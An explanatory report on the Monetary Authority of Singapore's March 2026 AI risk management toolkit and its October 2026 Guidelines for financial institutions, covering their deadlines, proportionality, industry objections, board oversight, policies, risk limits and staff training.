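# The Monetary Authority of Singapore's AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions

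## What MAS published in March 2026 and how it came about

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and the regulator of its banks, insurers, asset managers and other financial firms. On 20 March 2026 it published a toolkit to help those firms manage the risks of artificial intelligence. The toolkit covers who in a firm should be accountable for AI, how the firm can keep track of its systems and rate their risk, what checks a system should pass before launch, and what staff should watch for afterwards. It came out of Project MindForge, a collaboration between MAS and industry that began in 2023. MAS also announced a workgroup to continue this work under its BuildFin.ai programme, which brings together financial firms, technology providers and research institutes.

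MAS sets out its own expectations of firms in a separate document, the Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management (the Guidelines). MAS issued them on 7 October 2026, and according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. In March they were still a draft, and the MindForge members had arranged the toolkit to match it. In *Creating the future of finance*, a speech he gave as MAS's managing director, Chia (2025) said the Guidelines would require firms to assess risk materiality, meaning how much risk a use of AI carries, and the toolkit would give examples of how firms do this. He also said the Guidelines would stay at the level of principles, while the industry guidance could change as practice developed.

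### Three documents, two publication dates

The toolkit consists of a 26-page Executive Handbook, a 173-page Operationalisation Handbook and a 23-page set of implementation examples, according to the Business Times report *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026). The Executive Handbook is for senior managers and contains 17 recommendations, which the consortium calls Considerations, each with a set of actions, called Practices, for carrying it out. The Operationalisation Handbook (from here on, the handbook) explains the Practices in detail, with illustrations from member firms, according to a summary by the law firm Linklaters. The implementation examples are case studies from DBS, Julius Baer, Prudential and an unnamed investment firm.

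The consortium published the Executive Handbook on 13 November 2025, so firms had the 17 Considerations for four months before they had the 173 pages on how to put them into practice. Chia announced the publication that day at the Singapore FinTech Festival and said a more detailed document would follow the next year. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Project MindForge*, a law firm's page, also gives November 2025. The March 2026 press release, which survives in full in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), mentions only the more detailed handbook and its supplement of case studies. Yeo's article, also from a law firm, instead presents all three documents as a new set in March 2026.

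### Traditional, generative and agentic AI

The toolkit covers three kinds of AI, which go wrong in different ways.

Traditional AI uses patterns in past data to make predictions or classify cases. Banks use it in anti-money-laundering systems to pick out suspicious transactions. MAS's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), an information paper on practice at selected banks, found that decision-tree models were common in this work. These models combine many trees of branching rules, with each new tree built to reduce the errors of an earlier one. Analysts can identify which inputs mattered most to the predictions, which gives the bank some way to explain why the system flagged a customer.

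Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images, using models trained on very large amounts of data. A bank might use it to summarise customer complaints. These summaries are harder to test than yes-or-no predictions, which a tester can check against the facts, because one complaint can have many acceptable summaries. A model that does well on general summarising tests may also do badly on letters about the bank's own services. The information paper proposes that the bank build a test set from its own records or have experts write good summaries for comparison. Most banks also take the underlying model from an outside supplier, and may not learn what data the supplier trained it on or how thoroughly the supplier tested it.

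Agentic AI plans and carries out steps towards a goal, often by using other software, with limited human direction. Chia gave the banking example of processing a credit application from underwriting, where the lender judges the borrower's ability to repay, through to approval. When an assistant only drafts a credit memo, the person who reads it makes the decision. But an agent that handles the whole application could misread an income figure at the start and approve the application based on that mistake without anyone checking it. These agents usually contain a generative model, so they have the same testing problem.

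### From the FEAT principles to the draft Guidelines

MAS began by working with the industry in 2018 to produce 14 principles for the use of AI and data analytics, covering fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). But a bank needs more than a principle of fairness to find out whether its lending model is fair. In November 2019, MAS began working with an industry consortium on this practical side through the Veritas Initiative. Between 2020 and 2023, the initiative produced methods for assessing a system against the FEAT principles, along with case studies and its own toolkit.

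After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, banks took an interest in generative AI systems newer than the FEAT principles. MAS announced Project MindForge in June 2023. In its first phase, six banks (Citi, DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Standard Chartered and UOB) worked with the Association of Banks in Singapore, Accenture, Google and Microsoft to examine whether FEAT and Veritas were enough for generative AI. They concluded that it posed risks beyond those FEAT and Veritas covered. The resulting white paper, the MindForge Consortium's *Emerging Risks and Opportunities of Generative AI for Banks*, sorts the risks into seven groups.

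Four of the groups follow the FEAT headings. The other three cover breaches of law or regulation, unstable or poorly monitored systems, and threats to the security of data and systems. These three include some of the best-known problems of generative AI. Hallucination, where a model states something false as fact, comes under monitoring and stability. Data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts a model's training data, comes under cyber and data security. The consortium compiled the list through workshops and consultations among its members, drawing mainly on their experience with language models, and described it as non-exhaustive. The list is informed opinion from an early stage, when most financial firms still limited generative AI to internal and low-risk work.

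Secondary sources are also inconsistent about the dates of this phase. According to Fintech News Singapore, it ended on 15 November 2023, and the full white paper came out in May 2024. Only an executive summary was available in between, and RegTech Analyst's *MAS spearheads Generative AI framework with new MindForge project* gave January as the expected date for the full text. Rajah & Tann's page gives 13 November 2025 as the date MAS announced the end of the phase, which cannot be right because MAS had already described the phase's results in its 2024 information paper.

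That information paper came from a thematic review, in which a supervisor looks at one subject across several firms. In mid-2024 MAS reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models. It published the results on 5 December 2024 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management*, 2024). The banks had mostly extended their existing arrangements for model risk, data, technology and outside suppliers to cover AI, rather than building separate ones. Several had added a forum where the departments responsible for these areas met to deal with AI together. Most kept a formal AI inventory, a record of where the bank uses AI. To rate a system's risk, they looked at its impact on the bank and its customers, the complexity of the technology, and the bank's reliance on it.

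These banks were still at an early stage of using generative AI. They were using or testing it to help staff with coding, summarising and searching internal documents, and generally kept a person between the model and the customer. They reported, among other difficulties, that there were few accepted ways to explain a generative model's output and that suppliers were reluctant to disclose how they had built their models.

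MAS conducted the review to collect good practices for others to copy, so the paper is a poor guide to how often banks fell short. It reports its findings in terms of "most", "some" or "a few" banks. MAS reviewed only banks, but said the practices should generally apply to other financial institutions and that it was considering supervisory guidance for all financial institutions in the following year.

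MAS published the draft Guidelines on 13 November 2025, with comments due by 31 January 2026. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), a copy of that day's press release, states that they built on the 2024 review and on discussions with firms. The draft called for an inventory and for risk assessments based on impact, complexity and reliance, the same three dimensions that MAS had found in use at the banks. The technology had changed since then. Chia described AI assistants in use or on trial in credit underwriting and fraud detection, and autonomous agents as an emerging use, and the draft explicitly covered AI agents. He also said that one reason for acting was that firms had told MAS they wanted more regulatory clarity.

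### Who wrote the toolkit

A consortium developed the toolkit in a project led by MAS. In its March release, MAS referred to 24 leading banks, insurers, capital market firms "and other industry partners", without making clear whether the 24 included the partners. Human Resources Online's *MAS unveils AI Risk Management Toolkit for Singapore's financial services sector* (2026) counted 34 members alongside MAS. Rajah & Tann give a membership list that resolves most of this uncertainty.

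| Type of member | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 12 | Citi, DBS, GXS, HSBC, Julius Baer, Maybank, MUFG Bank, OCBC, SMBC, Standard Chartered, UBS, UOB |
| Insurers | 8 | AIA, Great Eastern Life, HSBC Life, Income Insurance, Manulife, MSIG, Munich Re, Prudential |
| Capital market firms | 4 | BlackRock, Eastspring Investments, GIC, State Street |
| Industry associations | 5 | Associations for banks, general insurers, life insurers, investment managers and fintech firms |
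| Technology and consulting firms | 4 | Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft |

The figure of 24 counts only the financial institutions. Adding the associations and the technology and consulting firms brings the total to 33. It reaches 34 only if MAS itself is counted as a member, which probably explains the higher figure.

Most of the 24 are large, and several are local arms of global groups, with risk departments that a small fund manager or insurance broker does not have. Smaller firms were represented mainly through their trade associations. The consortium addresses these differences through proportionality. Linklaters reports that the Executive Handbook ties the extent of a firm's measures to the nature of its business, the scale of its AI use and its appetite for risk. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell AI services to financial firms, contributed to guidance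 on how their own customers should vet suppliers.

### The handbook's four parts and 17 Considerations

The handbook has four parts, in line with the draft Guidelines. "Scope and oversight" explains the basic concepts and how a firm should supervise its AI. "AI risk management" covers the firm-wide policies and systems needed to find AI, record it and rate its risk. "AI lifecycle management" covers the checks on each use case, meaning one AI system put to one purpose, from first proposal to retirement. "Enablers" covers the skills, infrastructure and other resources that the rest depends on.

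The table below shortens the Considerations and numbers them in the order Linklaters lists them. Their division among the four parts is inferred from the subject of each Consideration. A guardrail, in number 11, is a technical or procedural limit on what a system may take in, produce or do. Third-party AI is AI that someone other than the financial institution develops, operates or supplies.

| Part | No. | Consideration |
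|---|---|---|
| Scope and oversight | 1 | Define who is responsible for overseeing AI, including the board and senior management |
| AI risk management | 2 | Maintain effective AI policies, procedures and standards |
| | 3 | Bring AI risks into the firm-wide risk framework and risk appetite |
| | 4 | Improve purchasing, vendor assessment and contracts for third-party AI |
| | 5 | Rate the risk of each use case, apply controls in proportion, and review before and after deployment |
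| | 6 | Keep an inventory with core information on AI use cases |
| AI lifecycle management | 7 | Check the context and design of the use case against ethical, regulatory and internal standards |
| | 8 | Check the intended use of data against those standards |
| | 9 | Manage the risks and limitations of data during processing |
| | 10 | Assess the extra risks that a third-party AI product brings to the use case |
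| | 11 | Build in guardrails and choose measures of performance and risk |
| | 12 | Test and review thoroughly before deployment |
| | 13 | Prepare monitoring and contingency plans, and choose a form of launch that suits the risk |
| | 14 | Monitor the system in use to see that it remains fit for purpose |
| | 15 | Record changes and review them appropriately |
| Enablers | 16 | Give employees the skills, knowledge and culture to manage AI risk |
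| | 17 | Support AI deployment so that it is fit for purpose |

Consideration 17 is vague in this form. MAS's release puts infrastructure and resources under "Enablers", so it presumably concerns the technical platforms a firm uses to run its AI.

Third-party AI appears twice because a firm deals with it both in its general approach to vendors and in individual projects. Suppose a bank wants to buy a generative model to summarise customer complaints (this example is not from the toolkit). Under number 4, the bank would already have standard contract terms and a way of assessing any AI vendor. Under number 10, the project team would look at what this model might get wrong with these complaints. It might, for example, leave out the sentence in which a customer reports a fraud, even if the vendor had passed the general assessment.

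## Working out what applies to a firm and by when

The handbook is advice from an industry consortium, so a firm breaks no rule by managing its AI differently. The Guidelines are not legally binding either, but MAS considers them when it supervises a firm. Binding laws and notices on matters such as technology and customer data also apply to AI systems.

### The legal force of each text

MAS classifies the texts it issues by their legal effect. The table below gives the parts of the classification most relevant to AI, as reproduced by the compliance website AML-CFT. The last row is an addition, because the classification covers only MAS's own instruments.

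| Text | Binding? | If a firm does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts of Parliament and the regulations made under them | Yes | The firm breaks the law and may commit a criminal offence |
| MAS notices, addressed to a class of firms | Yes | The firm may commit a criminal offence |
| MAS guidelines | No | No offence and no civil penalty, but MAS may rate the firm as riskier |
| MAS circulars, issued for information | No | No legal effect |
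| The MindForge handbook | No | No consequence of its own |

MAS describes guidelines as principles or "best practice standards" and encourages firms to observe their spirit. A firm that falls short faces no prosecution or fine for that alone, but how well it observes the guidelines may affect MAS's overall risk assessment of it. Supervisors generally spend more time on the firms they consider risky, so a poor assessment can mean more inspections and more pressure to fix the problem.

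MAS's powers go further in outsourcing. According to Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*, MAS can require a firm to change or replace an outsourcing arrangement, or bring the service back in-house. It can also contact the firm's regulators in other countries. A bank that rents an AI model from an outside company could face these measures if the contract counts as outsourcing.

Notices are stricter than guidelines. Breaching the Notice on Technology Risk Management, for example, is an offence, according to Baker McKenzie. A notice of this kind still applies to a bank when the system at fault is an AI system, even though the Guidelines on AI are voluntary.

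To take an example that is not from the toolkit, a bank's chatbot might reveal one customer's balance to another. If the bank had barely tested the chatbot, it would have fallen short of the Guidelines, and MAS could count that against it. The disclosure could also break Singapore's laws on banking secrecy and personal data, which carry penalties. The bank would have the same duties under those laws even if it had followed the handbook, although its test records would help it show what care it had taken.

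The Guidelines set expectations rather than legal requirements, but commentators often describe them in stronger terms. A Linklaters note on the draft, published by Conventus Law, refers to detailed controls that firms "must adopt". Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the policy, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, lists "requirements" that "enter into force". The difference between an expectation and a requirement may matter little in practice to a large bank, because it depends on MAS for its licence and deals with MAS's supervisors all year.

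### Who and what the final Guidelines cover

The Guidelines that MAS issued on 7 October 2026 apply to every financial institution, including small ones, and to every form of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. The law firm Hogan Lovells, writing about the draft, lists banks, insurers, capital markets intermediaries and payment providers among the firms covered. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Guidelines also apply on a group basis, so a financial group based in Singapore should probably count its subsidiaries' AI as well as its own.

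MAS set out four key expectations:

- The board and senior management should oversee AI risks, with clear accountability. According to Tan (2026), in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*, this includes setting the firm's risk appetite, its management frameworks, and its policies and procedures.
- The firm should identify, assess and manage AI risks across the whole life of a system.
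- It should manage the risks of third-party AI, for which it remains accountable, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports.
- It should apply the Guidelines in proportion to its risks.

MAS intended the Guidelines to complement the older FEAT principles, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*. A lender therefore still has to consider whether its model treats applicants fairly. The Guidelines cover how it organises that work and who is responsible for it.

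The Guidelines cover the risks of a firm's own use of AI. A separate taskforce deals with attackers who use AI against firms. MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore formed it in July 2026 to strengthen the sector's cyber and technology resilience against risks from the most advanced AI models, Tan reports. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents, so it may add to the Guidelines.

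### The two deadlines

Firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the Guidelines from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Tan gives both dates with the section numbers. Xinhua gives only the 2027 date and says firms may implement the Guidelines in phases, so someone who reads only that report could think that everything is due in 2027 or that firms can choose their own phases.

Digital Policy Alert gives the same two dates by subject, with 2027 for oversight and risk management systems and 2028 for life-cycle controls and capability. The draft covered these four subjects in the same order. The table combines the two accounts, so the way it matches section numbers to subjects is an inference, as is the way it matches them to the toolkit's 17 Considerations.

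| Section | Subject | Date | Related Considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Oversight of AI risk by the board and senior management | 7 October 2027 | 1 |
| 4 | Firm-wide systems, policies and procedures for managing AI risk | 7 October 2027 | 2 to 6 |
| 5 | Controls over the life of an AI system | 7 October 2028 | 7 to 15 |
| 6 | The skills, people and technology needed to use AI | 7 October 2028 | 16 and 17 |

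Sections 1 and 2 have no date of their own, presumably because they introduce the document and set its scope.

Under this timetable, a firm first appoints the people responsible, writes its policies, and records and rates its AI. It then has another year to bring the testing, monitoring and other controls on each system up to the expected standard. This order is practical because a firm must find its systems before it can rate their risk, and it uses those ratings to decide how strictly to control each one.

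Some of the later work still has to start early. Directors cannot oversee AI in October 2027 if they do not understand it, so at least their training belongs in the first phase. Third-party AI will probably fall under both dates, since it involves firm-wide policies and checks on individual products. A firm signing a three-year contract with an AI supplier in early 2027 would do well to negotiate for the test results and notices of change it will need in 2028.

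The published dates do not distinguish between new systems and those already in use, so the cautious reading is that a credit model launched in 2023 should meet Section 5 by October 2028. Bringing an old system up to standard can take longer than building a new one to meet it, because the people who chose the old system's data may have left without recording their reasons. In December 2026, a firm had ten months until the first date and 22 until the second. It could use those ten months to find out which of its older systems lack such records.

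### How the final version differs from the draft

The clearest change from the draft is that firms get more time to meet some of the requirements. The draft proposed a single 12-month transition period, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). The final version keeps 12 months for oversight and firm-wide systems but allows 24 months for life-cycle controls and capability. A firm that based its project plan on the draft can therefore keep the same length for the first phase and has an extra year for the second.

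The broad design has not changed since the draft, which had the same scope and four subject areas and also let firms adjust their measures to their use of AI. Hogan Lovells says MAS made the proposal because firms were using AI more widely and in more complex ways, and because risks including hallucinations, security weaknesses and misuse of personal data were growing. Neither reason had weakened by October 2026.

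MAS was still reviewing feedback on its draft Guidelines when the handbook came out, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore’s MAS Rolls Out AI Risk Toolkit*. The final Guidelines keep the draft's four areas, so a firm can still use the matching parts of the handbook to work through the Guidelines.

The match is less certain for definitions and individual expectations, where MAS could have changed a sentence without changing a heading. MAS said it would update the handbook periodically, but Digital Policy Alert's timeline lists no new edition after March. Until one appears, a firm should take each expectation from the final Guidelines and use the handbook for ways to meet it. Where the two differ, it should follow the Guidelines, because MAS will use those in its supervision.

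### Proportionality: an adviser with a chatbot and a bank that lends by algorithm

Proportionality means that a firm does more where its AI could do more harm. Sanganeria's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* reports that, under the draft, a firm that had not made AI part of its business would need only basic policies on its use. A firm that had built AI into its business would need the full set of measures. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) similarly describes a range from baseline policies to controls over the full life cycle. The final version keeps this principle. Tan reports that firms should judge how best to meet the expectations based on the nature and scale of their AI use.

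Two invented firms show how wide the range is. The first is a financial adviser whose eight employees use a general-purpose chatbot to tidy up emails and summarise market reports. The firm has built no AI, and its staff could do this work themselves if the chatbot stopped working.

A short written policy could cover most of what this firm needs. It would name the tools staff may use, forbid them to enter client details into any unapproved tool, require a person to check anything that goes to a client, and name the director to whom staff report mistakes. The firm's list of AI might have two entries. The firm would still need to tell staff about the policy and occasionally check whether they follow it, but it would have no reason to set up an AI committee or hire a specialist to test the chatbot.

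The second firm is a bank that uses an algorithm to approve or reject personal loans. An error could wrongly deny credit to thousands of people or leave the bank with loans that borrowers cannot repay. The bank also relies on the system every day and may struggle to explain individual decisions. The system ranks well above the adviser's chatbot on impact, complexity and reliance, the three dimensions of the risk assessment.

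This bank would need the fuller set of controls. Before launch, it would check whether its past lending data was suitable for predicting repayment and whether the model made more mistakes about some customer groups than others. Someone who did not build the model would review it. After launch, staff would watch for a rise in defaults or an unusual change in approval rates, and would need a way to stop the system and assess applications by hand. The board would have to know that the bank lends this way and decide how much of the risk to accept.

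Proportionality applies within a firm as well as between firms. The same bank may have a tool that finds free meeting rooms, and running the lending model's tests on it would waste the testers' time. Size alone is therefore a poor guide, and a lender with 15 employees that lets an algorithm decide every loan has more in common with the bank than with the adviser.

A firm's position can also change without any new purchase. If the advisers began asking their chatbot which funds suit a particular client, the same software would be influencing financial advice, and the short policy would no longer be enough. A firm that claims to need only light controls should be able to explain why, and to say what change in use would make it reconsider.

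Sanganeria reports that the draft also allowed local branches and subsidiaries of foreign groups to use their parent company's framework. That could save a small Singapore office from writing its own policies, but the office would still need to check that the framework covers what MAS expects and the AI its staff use.

### ASIFMA's objections and MAS's answer

Large international firms had different concerns from the small adviser. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), which represents many of them, wrote to MAS on 30 January 2026, the day before the consultation closed. ASIFMA (2026) supported the aim of promoting responsible AI while protecting financial stability, consumers and markets. It asked MAS to use the definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), keep its terms consistent and avoid burdening firms unduly.

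The draft defined AI as a model, a system or a use case, according to Baker McKenzie, and a firm's total depends on which of these it counts. For example, a bank that uses one language model to summarise complaints and draft emails in one application, and to search its internal policies in another, has one model, two systems and three use cases. If one department counts models and another counts use cases, the bank's inventory will be unreliable, and its board will not know whether a report of "12 AI systems" is complete.

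The OECD defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU's AI Act uses a very similar definition. A bank operating in Singapore and Frankfurt could then decide once, for both regulators, whether a piece of software counts as AI.

MAS still had good reason to include use cases, because the risk of a language model depends heavily on its purpose. The same model can be harmless when it drafts an invitation and dangerous when it advises a customer on a pension, and a firm that recorded only the system could miss the difference. A firm can follow both approaches by using the OECD definition to decide what counts as AI, and then recording and rating each use separately.

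The burden on a firm also depends on how far the Guidelines overlap with rules it already follows. Banks manage technology risk under MAS's guidelines and its binding notice, which cover matters such as system security that also arise with AI. If a bank treats the AI Guidelines as a separate exercise, two teams may test the security of the same system and write two reports. A bank can avoid this by extending its existing arrangements to AI, as most banks in MAS's 2024 review had done, though a smaller firm may have fewer arrangements to extend.

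Tan writes that MAS reported "strong support" from consultation respondents for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. This is MAS's own summary, and firms can support such an approach while objecting to many of its details, as ASIFMA did.

MAS partly addressed concerns about the burden by giving firms an additional year for life-cycle controls and capability. Firms have the most to do in these sections because the controls apply to every system. Many firms may have asked for more time, so the change cannot be credited to ASIFMA alone. MAS kept the wide scope. The public reports of the final Guidelines do not show whether MAS adopted the OECD definition or resolved the problem of overlapping rules. A firm that built its inventory on the OECD definition should therefore check the inventory against the final text before relying on it.

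### Firms that operate in several countries

A bank that lends to individuals in both Singapore and the European Union faces two quite different sets of rules. The EU's AI Act is a binding law with fines. It classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, with an exception for fraud detection. Companies that build high-risk systems have duties on risk management, data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Banks that use them must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the systems and assign competent people to oversee them.

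Under the Guidelines, a firm rates the risk of each use itself, which gives it more freedom but also more to justify. The Guidelines also cover systems outside the EU AI Act's list. The Act's creditworthiness category covers only individuals, for example, but the Guidelines apply in full to a model that assesses loans to companies. In a note carried by Conventus Law, Linklaters called the draft less prescriptive than the EU law but still expected many firms in Singapore to need major compliance work.

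The EU has postponed its duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). That is about two months after MAS's first date and ten months before its second. A bank that uses the same credit-scoring system in both places will therefore need its testing, documentation and human oversight ready for the EU first. It can reuse much of that work in Singapore, provided it also tests the system on Singapore customers, since a model that predicts repayment well in Germany may do worse in Singapore.

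The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, has also been working in 2026 on sound practices for the use of AI in finance. Its recommendations take effect when national authorities such as MAS adopt them; they do not bind firms directly. A firm in Singapore can therefore plan its deadlines around the Guidelines and treat the Board's work as a sign of where later guidance may go.

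## Assigning responsibility, writing policies and training staff

To meet MAS's expectation of board and management oversight, a firm must decide who is responsible for what and give those people usable policies, training and technology. Five of the toolkit's Considerations cover this work: oversight (1), policies (2), firm-wide risk management (3), skills (16) and support for deployment (17).

### The board, senior management and the three lines

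Consideration 1 calls for a "clearly defined AI governance operating model", in Linklaters' summary. Under such a model, everyone knows who makes which decision. The draft Guidelines made the board and senior management collectively responsible for having adequate ways to identify, assess and reduce AI risks, according to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*. A firm still has to divide that work between them, or each may assume the other has done it.

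ASIFMA objected that the draft's list of board duties was too detailed. It wanted the board to set the overall tone, strategy and risk appetite (how much risk the firm will accept), and to leave implementation and daily oversight to its committees and senior management. Boards usually handle other risks this way, and directors who meet a few times a year cannot approve every AI system. But a board must see results to tell whether managers are following its strategy, so it needs regular figures on the firm's AI and an occasional close look at one important system.

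Below the board, many firms divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". The first line is the business staff who take the risk, the second is the risk and compliance staff who set standards and challenge the first line, and the third is internal audit, which checks the work of both. *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* recommends this model to AI companies because responsibility for AI risk is often unclear, and suggests that it could expose gaps in risk coverage. Linklaters' list of the Considerations does not mention the model, but a bank that already uses it for credit or fraud risk can extend it to AI.

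The table applies it to a bank that uses a generative model to summarise customer complaints. This example does not come from the toolkit.

| Who | What they decide or do | Record they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Approves how much risk of mishandled complaints the bank will accept, and questions managers about breaches | Risk appetite statement, board minutes |
| Senior management | Sets policies and limits, names the system's owner, and pays for staff and tools | Policies, letter of appointment, budget |
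| Head of complaints, the system's owner (first line) | Proposes the system, answers for its results, and stops using it if it goes wrong | Signed proposal, monthly results |
| Risk and compliance (second line) | Set the standard for testing, challenge the owner's risk rating, and can block the launch | Written challenges and the owner's replies |
| Internal audit (third line) | Checks whether the owner and the risk staff did what the policy requires | Audit report to the board |

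The system's owner is the head of complaints rather than the engineer who built it, because the owner has to weigh the time saved against the harm of a bad summary. The owner also needs the power to send staff back to reading the letters in full.

People who understand AI are scarce, so the same experts may help build a system and later review it. IBM, which sells AI services to banks, advises them to set up a central team of specialists that supplies templates, training and a safe environment for experiments, and to give this team a seat on the committee that approves standards. The team could then be judging its own work, so a bank that follows this advice should have someone else approve the systems the team helped to build.

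A financial adviser with eight employees does not have enough people for three lines of defence. One director could be responsible for its short AI policy, and a colleague who did not help write the policy could check a few client letters every quarter.

Large banks also have to decide whether one executive should lead on AI. Deloitte's *Banking on trust* found that banks with more effective AI governance were more likely to have a visible leader for it, such as a chief AI officer or a senior technology executive. Banks with less effective governance more often added the job to a broader role. This correlation may arise because banks that invest heavily in AI are more likely to have both a visible leader and effective governance. Appointing an executive will not help much if that person lacks the authority to stop a launch.

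### A new committee or an existing one

An AI system can raise privacy, security, legal and purchasing issues at once, and a department that looks only at its own part may miss how they combine. The draft Guidelines therefore proposed that a firm set up a dedicated committee, with members from several functions, if its overall exposure to AI risk was material.

ASIFMA opposed making this mandatory. It argued that MAS's real aim was oversight across departments, and that most firms already had bodies that could provide it, such as risk and cybersecurity committees. It also wanted international groups to be able to use global or regional committees, because parent companies often develop AI tools centrally. For the same reason, it asked MAS to allow the senior risk officer responsible for AI to be based outside Singapore.

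Members of an existing committee already have authority and know the firm's other risks. A team launching a chatbot also wouldn't have to explain the same security problem to two committees. But AI may get little time on a crowded agenda, and members chosen for their knowledge of credit may not know what to ask about a language model.

A new committee can give AI more time and bring in the right people. IBM's version, an "AI Council", has members from model risk, compliance, information security and the business departments. It settles disputes about how risky a system is, approves standards and resolves problems that staff refer to it. Several of the banks in MAS's 2024 review had added a similar forum. But business managers may come to see AI risk as the committee's job and stop looking for it themselves.

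ASIFMA's case is strong for firms with only a few AI systems but weaker for global committees, since head office may see a chatbot as trivial even if it serves most of a Singapore branch's customers. ASIFMA accepted that a firm relying on its parent's arrangements should show how it had adapted them locally. For example, the firm could give a local executive the power to suspend the chatbot without waiting for head office.

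ASIFMA also asked MAS to explain when AI risk becomes material enough to justify a committee. Neither Tan nor Xinhua mentions a committee in reporting on the final Guidelines, so a firm should check Section 3 before relying on the draft's proposal or ASIFMA's alternative. Whichever committee it chooses, the firm should put in writing which AI decisions the committee makes, which departments must attend and who decides when they disagree.

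### Policies that staff can apply

Consideration 2 calls for policies, procedures and standards that define the main AI concepts, processes and responsibilities. For example, a bank's policy might require an independent review of any AI system that affects customers. The standard would set the level of testing required, such as a minimum of 500 real complaints, and the procedure would specify which form the project team fills in and where to send it. With only the policy, each department would do a different kind of review.

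Bird & Bird's *Singapore MAS Consults on Proposed Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* expected generative AI in particular to require changes to firms' existing frameworks. For instance, a bank's rules on models may assume that its own staff built the model and can inspect it, which is rarely true of a language model rented from a supplier.

The definition of AI needs the most care because it determines which tools the rest of the policy covers. Under the draft, firms needed only basic policies for AI that was not an integrated part of their business processes, such as AI used to summarise research papers. ASIFMA found the boundary unclear and pointed to a footnote suggesting that some controls might apply even to these uses. It proposed treating a tool as integrated if it could produce content for clients.

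A firm can avoid much of this difficulty by defining AI broadly and varying the controls. An analyst's summarising tool may need no formal testing, but it is still AI, and if the policy excludes it, the analyst has no rule on whether confidential papers may go into it.

### Turning risk appetite into a limit

Consideration 3 adds AI to the firm-wide risk framework, the set of categories, ratings and reports that a firm uses for all its risks. Many AI risks fit the existing categories. A lending model that misjudges borrowers creates credit risk, and a chatbot that misleads customers creates the same legal risk as an employee who misleads them. A separate category for AI can help directors see the total AI risk, but the firm must avoid counting the same loss twice.

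Risk appetite is harder, because firms often state it too vaguely for anyone to tell whether they have exceeded it. If a bank's board approved the statement "We have a low appetite for AI errors that harm customers" (this example is not from the toolkit), nobody could use it to judge whether last month's errors were acceptable.

To make the statement checkable, managers could start with one harmful error, when the complaint summariser omits a fact that would have changed how the bank handled the complaint. Each month, staff would compare 400 randomly chosen summaries with the original letters and count these omissions.

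| Element | What the bank sets |
|---|---|
| Measure | Serious omissions in a monthly random sample of 400 summaries |
| Warning level | 4 omissions (1%) |
| Limit | 8 omissions (2%) |
| Owner | Head of complaints |
| At the warning level | The owner looks for the cause and reports to the risk department within five working days |
| At the limit | The owner suspends the system that day and staff read the letters in full. The chief risk officer decides when to restart it, and the board's risk committee hears of the breach at its next meeting |

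The bank should be able to explain how it arrived at the percentages. A sensible starting point is how often its employees leave out such facts when they write the summaries themselves.

It also has to allow for chance. If 2% of the system's summaries really contain serious omissions, a sample of 400 will include eight or more of them in only about 55% of months, so the limit alone would miss the problem almost half the time. The sample would include four or more in about 96% of months, so the warning level catches most of what the limit misses. However, a system with a true rate of 0.5%, which the bank would probably be happy with, would set off a false alarm at the warning level about one month in seven.

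The owner should not be able to change the limit. A head of complaints who needs the system to meet a deadline has a reason to raise the limit from eight to twelve, so the chief risk officer should make that decision.

The board also needs a measure for the whole firm, because it would learn little from a hundred separate limits. It might ask how many high-risk systems are more than 30 days overdue for review, and expect the answer to be none.

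### Skills and infrastructure

Consideration 16 covers the skills, knowledge and culthat employees need to manage AI risk. Hogan Lovells reports that, in the draft, MAS expected firms to use recruitment, training and regular reviews to ensure that the people who develop or deploy AI are competent and conduct themselves properly. ASIFMA supported AI training or suitable knowledge for boards and senior managers too, and compared this to what MAS already expects of them on technology risk.

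Different groups need different training. The following suggestions are illustrations, not the handbook's syllabus.

Directors need to know where the firm depends on AI, what could go wrong there and what the figures in their reports mean, but they do not need to know how to build a model. A useful exercise would be for them to read a report showing nine serious omissions in the complaint summaries and decide what to ask management.

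Developers usually know the technology better than the rules. They need to learn which customer data they may use, how to test for the harms the bank cares about and what to write down so that a reviewer can repeat their work. Risk staff and auditors, who often know the rules better than the technology, need enough technical knowledge to notice when a test is too easy.

Ordinary users need to know which tools they may use, what information they must keep out of them and how to report a mistake. They also need practice in spotting errors, because fluent text is easy to trust. The bank could give complaints staff 20 summaries, five of them with a known omission, and see how many of the omissions they find. It would learn more from the results than from a list of who attended a course.

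Training is of little use to people who cannot act on it. Under the draft, firms were expected to give those who monitor AI both the capability and the authority to do so. A loan officer who is allowed to overrule the lending model, but whose bonus depends on how many cases they close per day, will probably overrule it less often than the bank intended.

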